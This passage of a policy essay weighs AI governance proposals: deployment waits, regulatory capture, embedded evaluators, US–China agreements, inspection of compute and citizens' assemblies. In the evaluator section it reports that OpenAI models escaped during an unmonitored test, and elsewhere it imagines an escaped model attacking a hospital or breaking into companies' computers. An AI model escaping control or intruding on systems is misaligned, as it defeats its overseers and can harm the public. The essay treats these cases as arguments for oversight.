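According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is roughly what the race models would predict, since a company will accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

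A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when progress is faster. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each generation of models and does nothing useful while waiting. A 60-day wait would make each generation take about a third longer. If AI cut the building time to two weeks, the same wait would make each generation take more than five times as long, and a 14-day wait would double the time. The real delay would be shorter, since the developer could keep working with its previous model.

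The timing suits Gan's scenario, in which three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Gan assumes this concentration, but the assumption is natural if more capable models are harder to control.

The rule would be hard to write. If it applied only to a "much stronger" model, a developer could build a series of slightly stronger ones and never have to wait. Lawmakers would need an agreed measure of strength and would need to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait rather than its immediate predecessor. The law would bind only developers in the country that passed it.

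### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences the rules meant to restrain it so much that they serve the industry instead of the public. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection to the September proposal. Karpf agrees that a race among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he doesn't want Amodei to set the pace. Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a rule that slows everyone down.

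Karpf's argument supports regulation that the industry doesn't control, while Sacks, the other critic, treated the companies' own promises as sufficient. Rejecting Amodei's plan because a company proposed it would leave the companies to regulate themselves, which is what Karpf objects to most.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has long called for well-considered regulation even though this brought accusations of capture. That shows consistency, but a company can consistently support rules that help it. The cost of Anthropic's own restraint is also uncertain. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to do it much harm. (The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery.)

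In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms want a common slowdown for selfish reasons, but it would also benefit the public. Amodei's self-interest is therefore a reason to examine his proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are bad.

The burdens each proposal imposes are more informative than the motives behind it. A wait before using the strongest models burdens companies that have such models, including Anthropic, but not a start-up that has none. Compulsory audits would burden smaller companies more. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, and one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. Desai similarly warns against making assessments so expensive that smaller firms can't take part. A law could avoid much of this problem by applying the expensive duties only to models with dangerous abilities.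 Legislators could also adopt Amodei's idea of a wait and decide its length on the advice of people who own no shares in AI companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A government could not enforce such rules without knowing what companies do internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six METR staff who have worked inside the company since October to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can make narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

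OpenAI followed in mid-November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are weaker than bank supervision, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank. METR has no legal power to stop a training run or a release. Its influence depends on what customers, journalists and governments do after reading its reports, so the right to publish is the most important part of the agreements.

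A redacted report can still be useful. In its October review, METR was able to tell readers that unpublished examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Redacting an evaluator's conclusion would do far more harm than redacting the details behind it.

Delays in publishing an evaluator's findings may matter more. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be dangerous. If an evaluator had found a serious fault at the start of that period and agreed to publish six weeks later, the public would have learned of it only after the release. A rule requiring publication before release, unless the delay protects people from an unrepaired security flaw, would prevent this.

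Evaluators can also miss problems that fall outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's models escaped during a test that the company hadn't thought dangerous enough to monitor. Evaluators whose scope reflected the same assumption would probably have missed the danger too. They would be more useful if they could choose some of what they examined.

Because METR works inside both companies, it may notice when both neglect the same precaution, as they did when they tested models without their usual monitoring. But if METR's methods have a blind spot, both companies will share it. OpenAI has some protection against this because it uses several evaluators.

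All these arrangements are voluntary. A law like the one Amodei proposes would make it harder for a company to replace evaluators who criticised it, especially if the company could not choose the replacements.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But on 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at the summit.

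Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to Thorbecke, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this military agreement.

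The incident channel may be the most useful result. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation over the channel could keep China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack by the US. The two countries can use the channel without trusting each other much or revealing their research.

The other results are too vague to restrain anyone. A person counts as "involved" in the decision whether they approve a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice or spend a day studying a single target. Without a text, the two governments may understand the promise differently. Nothing they announced limits the training of stronger models.

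An agreement between these two countries could cover most frontier developers but would leave out most of the people it affected. Christian Ryan, a foreign employee of Anthropic, nevertheless called a US-supported effort "existential" for both the liberties of the free world and general prosperity in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. Some outsiders would thus prefer an agreement made without them to no agreement. Others may fear that the two powers would use safety as an excuse to keep the technology for themselves.

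Requiring every country's consent would let any one of them block a useful joint effort. An agreement could instead take effect once the countries with most of the world's advanced computing power had joined, and remain open to the rest. Countries without frontier developers might join if they received access to AI services or a vote on later changes.

If China refused altogether, an American speed limit could still restrain competition among American companies, which for now seems fiercer than the race between governments. But China's best open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a single 90-day delay could use up nearly all of the American lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down, because some of them train their models on the outputs of American models and would have fewer new ones to use. An American law could suspend the limit if a foreign developer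 caught up, but that clause would have the same weakness as company policies that permit weaker safeguards when a rival weakens its own.

### Checking that a rival keeps its promise

RAND's numerical example of a race between two countries gives a rough idea of how good inspections have to be. Each country expects a payoff of 70 if both hold back and 65 if both accelerate, but a country that accelerates in secret expects 77.

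Suppose inspectors discover cheating with probability p, early enough for the rival to respond. The cheating country then expects

65p + 77(1 − p) = 77 − 12p

This is less than 70 when p is above 7/12, or about 58%, so inspectors can make cheating unattractive without catching every violation.

Inspectors have to catch a much larger share of violations if the prize is larger. If the winner received 400 instead of 100 and everything else stayed the same, they would have to catch 93%. The belief that the first superintelligence will bring permanent supremacy therefore also makes an agreement harder to enforce. Inspectors also need to avoid false alarms, because a country that wrongly thought its rival had cheated would start the race itself.

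Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily because the buildings use enormous amounts of electricity, but telling what the computers inside are doing is much harder. As Gan explains, capability research, safety research and services for customers all use the same chips. A country could promise to limit its research, then continue it while claiming that the chips were serving customers.

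Inspectors could learn more by examining records of the work on each machine or watching it directly. But anyone with that much access might also steal a model's weights or discover military secrets, so governments have good reasons to refuse. Researchers would have to find a way to prove how a country was using its chips without revealing the work itself. *Pacing the Frontier* admits that the world lacks the necessary technical and governance tools, so it asks for help developing them rather than for an immediate treaty.

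### How an assembly chosen by lot works

Companies and governments make all the decisions in the proposals so far. Ovadya's third path would bring in the public through assemblies of people chosen by lot.

The organiser of a citizens' assembly picks between 40 and 800 people at random, so that everyone in the population has a roughly equal chance of selection. Members receive pay for their time, often 40 hours or more, and help with childcare and similar obligations, because otherwise only people with free time would take part. They read briefing material, question experts and interested parties, and discuss the matter in groups with trained facilitators. They then agree on recommendations or a decision. Governments have used such assemblies hundreds of times, usually for questions with difficult trade-offs, such as how to reduce emissions or whether to keep building nuclear power plants.

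Even a small assembly can represent a large population fairly well. If 60% of the public would support a measure given time to study it, a randomly drawn assembly of 41 people would have a majority in favour about 90% of the time, and an assembly of 101 about 98% of the time. These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. If people who distrust technology companies were more likely to decline, they would be under-represented, and a larger assembly would not correct this.

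Most members would have no financial stake in the decision, so an assembly avoids the shared bias of a vote among developers. Its members could still all make the same mistake if they relied on the same misleading briefing. Whoever writes the briefing and selects the experts therefore has great influence. A company that wanted to publish a model could give the assembly its own test results without mentioning the tests it had not run. Ovadya would have independent organisations run the assemblies, and Ovadya and colleagues ask whether the information comes from a wide range of people, including those most affected.

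AI could help an assembly with translation, summaries and finding points of agreement. Ovadya advises caution about using AI to govern AI but thinks it may be necessary to keep up. The danger is clearest when a company's own model summarises the arguments for and against regulating that company.

### How much power the public gets

Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, a scale that measures how much of a decision a company or government has handed over. Their example is a set of rules about when an AI system may try to persuade people. The table applies the scale to an AI company.

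| Level | Who decides | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company alone | The company writes them |
| L1 | The company, after hearing the public | An assembly makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | The assembly, subject to a limited veto | The assembly writes complete rules, which take effect unless the company changes or rejects them by a procedure set in advance |
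| L3 | The assembly | The assembly's rules take effect unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
| L4 | The assembly, at times the company doesn't control | A new binding process starts automatically, for example when a new model is due for release |
| L5 | Several democratic bodies that check each other | These bodies also decide when and how to revise the rules |

The biggest change is from L2 to L3, where the company loses its veto. L4 closes a gap that remains at L3, where the company must obey an assembly but can avoid asking it about anything important because the company chooses when to call one.

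The best-known experiments reached only L1. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and assessed principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some principles slightly and used the result to train a research model. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. The project might have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would process the public's principles and when it could reject them. It would have reached L3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt them.

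Meta held larger consultations but gave participants no more power over its decisions. One consultation, on trade-offs between privacy and security, brought together people from 32 countries speaking 19 languages. Meta's later Community Forums covered AI and aimed to represent the public. They informed Meta's policies and products, but Meta could ignore their conclusions.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, which places it at L4, although its broader policy advice is only L1. The board was not designed to represent the public, and Meta gave no binding power to the more representative body it consulted.

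A higher level isn't always better, since a company could bind itself to the decision of a badly informed or manipulated assembly. A promise to obey also isn't enough if the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A contract that let an outside organisation sue, or a law that made the assembly's decision enforceable, would be stronger.

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the stakes justify the effort and expense. Publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic meets all three conditions. Deciding how formal a chatbot should be by default probably meets none, and users can choose for themselves. A company could use different levels of democratic control for different questions, or make a decision binding for only two years.

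### Whether joint decisions can keep up

Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress may need several years to act, and that in this time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to "the full country of geniuses", his phrase for millions of highly capable AI systems working together. He adds that governments are often right to be slow, because they have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

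Assemblies can be faster than legislatures. Ovadya suggests holding them every month or quarter and choosing the exact question just before each one begins, which removes the delay between noticing a problem and gathering people to discuss it. A company such as OpenAI or Google could use quarterly assemblies to update the principles its models follow.

This would fit fairly well with Amodei's proposed law. An organiser who had already recruited the members could brief them and hold 40 hours of meetings within a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14 days would hardly be enough, nor would the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. The length of the wait therefore determines how many people can take part in the decision and how much testing developers can do.

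If a model is breaking into other companies' computers, someone has to act within minutes, which is faster than an assembly or legislature can. But a democratic body could decide in advance what should trigger an emergency shutdown and who may order it, and review the decision afterwards.

Ovadya and colleagues also answer the objection that democratic countries would fall behind undemocratic ones if they consulted the public. They argue that countries race partly to protect democratic values, and that applying those values to AI shows what those countries are protecting. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't make a delay less harmful. Someone who expects a dictatorship to win the race will want evidence that an assembly can finish its work in time.

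### When joint control concentrates power

A body that can stop dangerous AI can also abuse its power. The six companies that signed the accord meet to set safety standards, but they could also use those meetings to agree to hold back cheaper products or to design standards that newcomers can't meet. A government with the power to block training could use it against a company that had annoyed the president. An international agency would be even more powerful if it could inspect every large data centre and order any of them to shut down.

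To guard against this, Ovadya and colleagues divide authority among several bodies at L5. In the Ostbelgien Model, which Ovadya describes, a small assembly decides which questions are important and a larger one answers them, so neither controls the whole process. Similarly, one body could inspect AI companies and another could decide what the companies may do.

Limiting the subjects that global rules cover also helps. Ovadya's example of a suitable global rule would keep AI systems from helping people develop chemical and biological weapons. An agency that could enforce only such a ban would be much less useful to a dictator than one with authority over everything that AI systems say.

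A worldwide assembly raises a harder question about who should have power. If 800 members were drawn in proportion to population, roughly 140 would come from China and 33 from the United States. The American government probably would not let such an assembly make binding rules for its companies, but people in India or Nigeria could reasonably ask why a country with 4% of the world's population should decide for them.

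Ovadya thinks China might accept global assemblies because they don't directly threaten its leaders. Parts of China have held similar deliberations, and Chinese citizens took part in a pilot for a global climate assembly. But he expects the Chinese government to insist on controlling how the proceedings and results reach people at home. Chinese members might then be unable to speak freely, and other countries would have reason to doubt that those members' votes reflected their own views. An advisory assembly could still show where ordinary people in rival countries agree, which might help their governments negotiate. Giving it binding power would be risky until members from every country could safely disagree with their own government.
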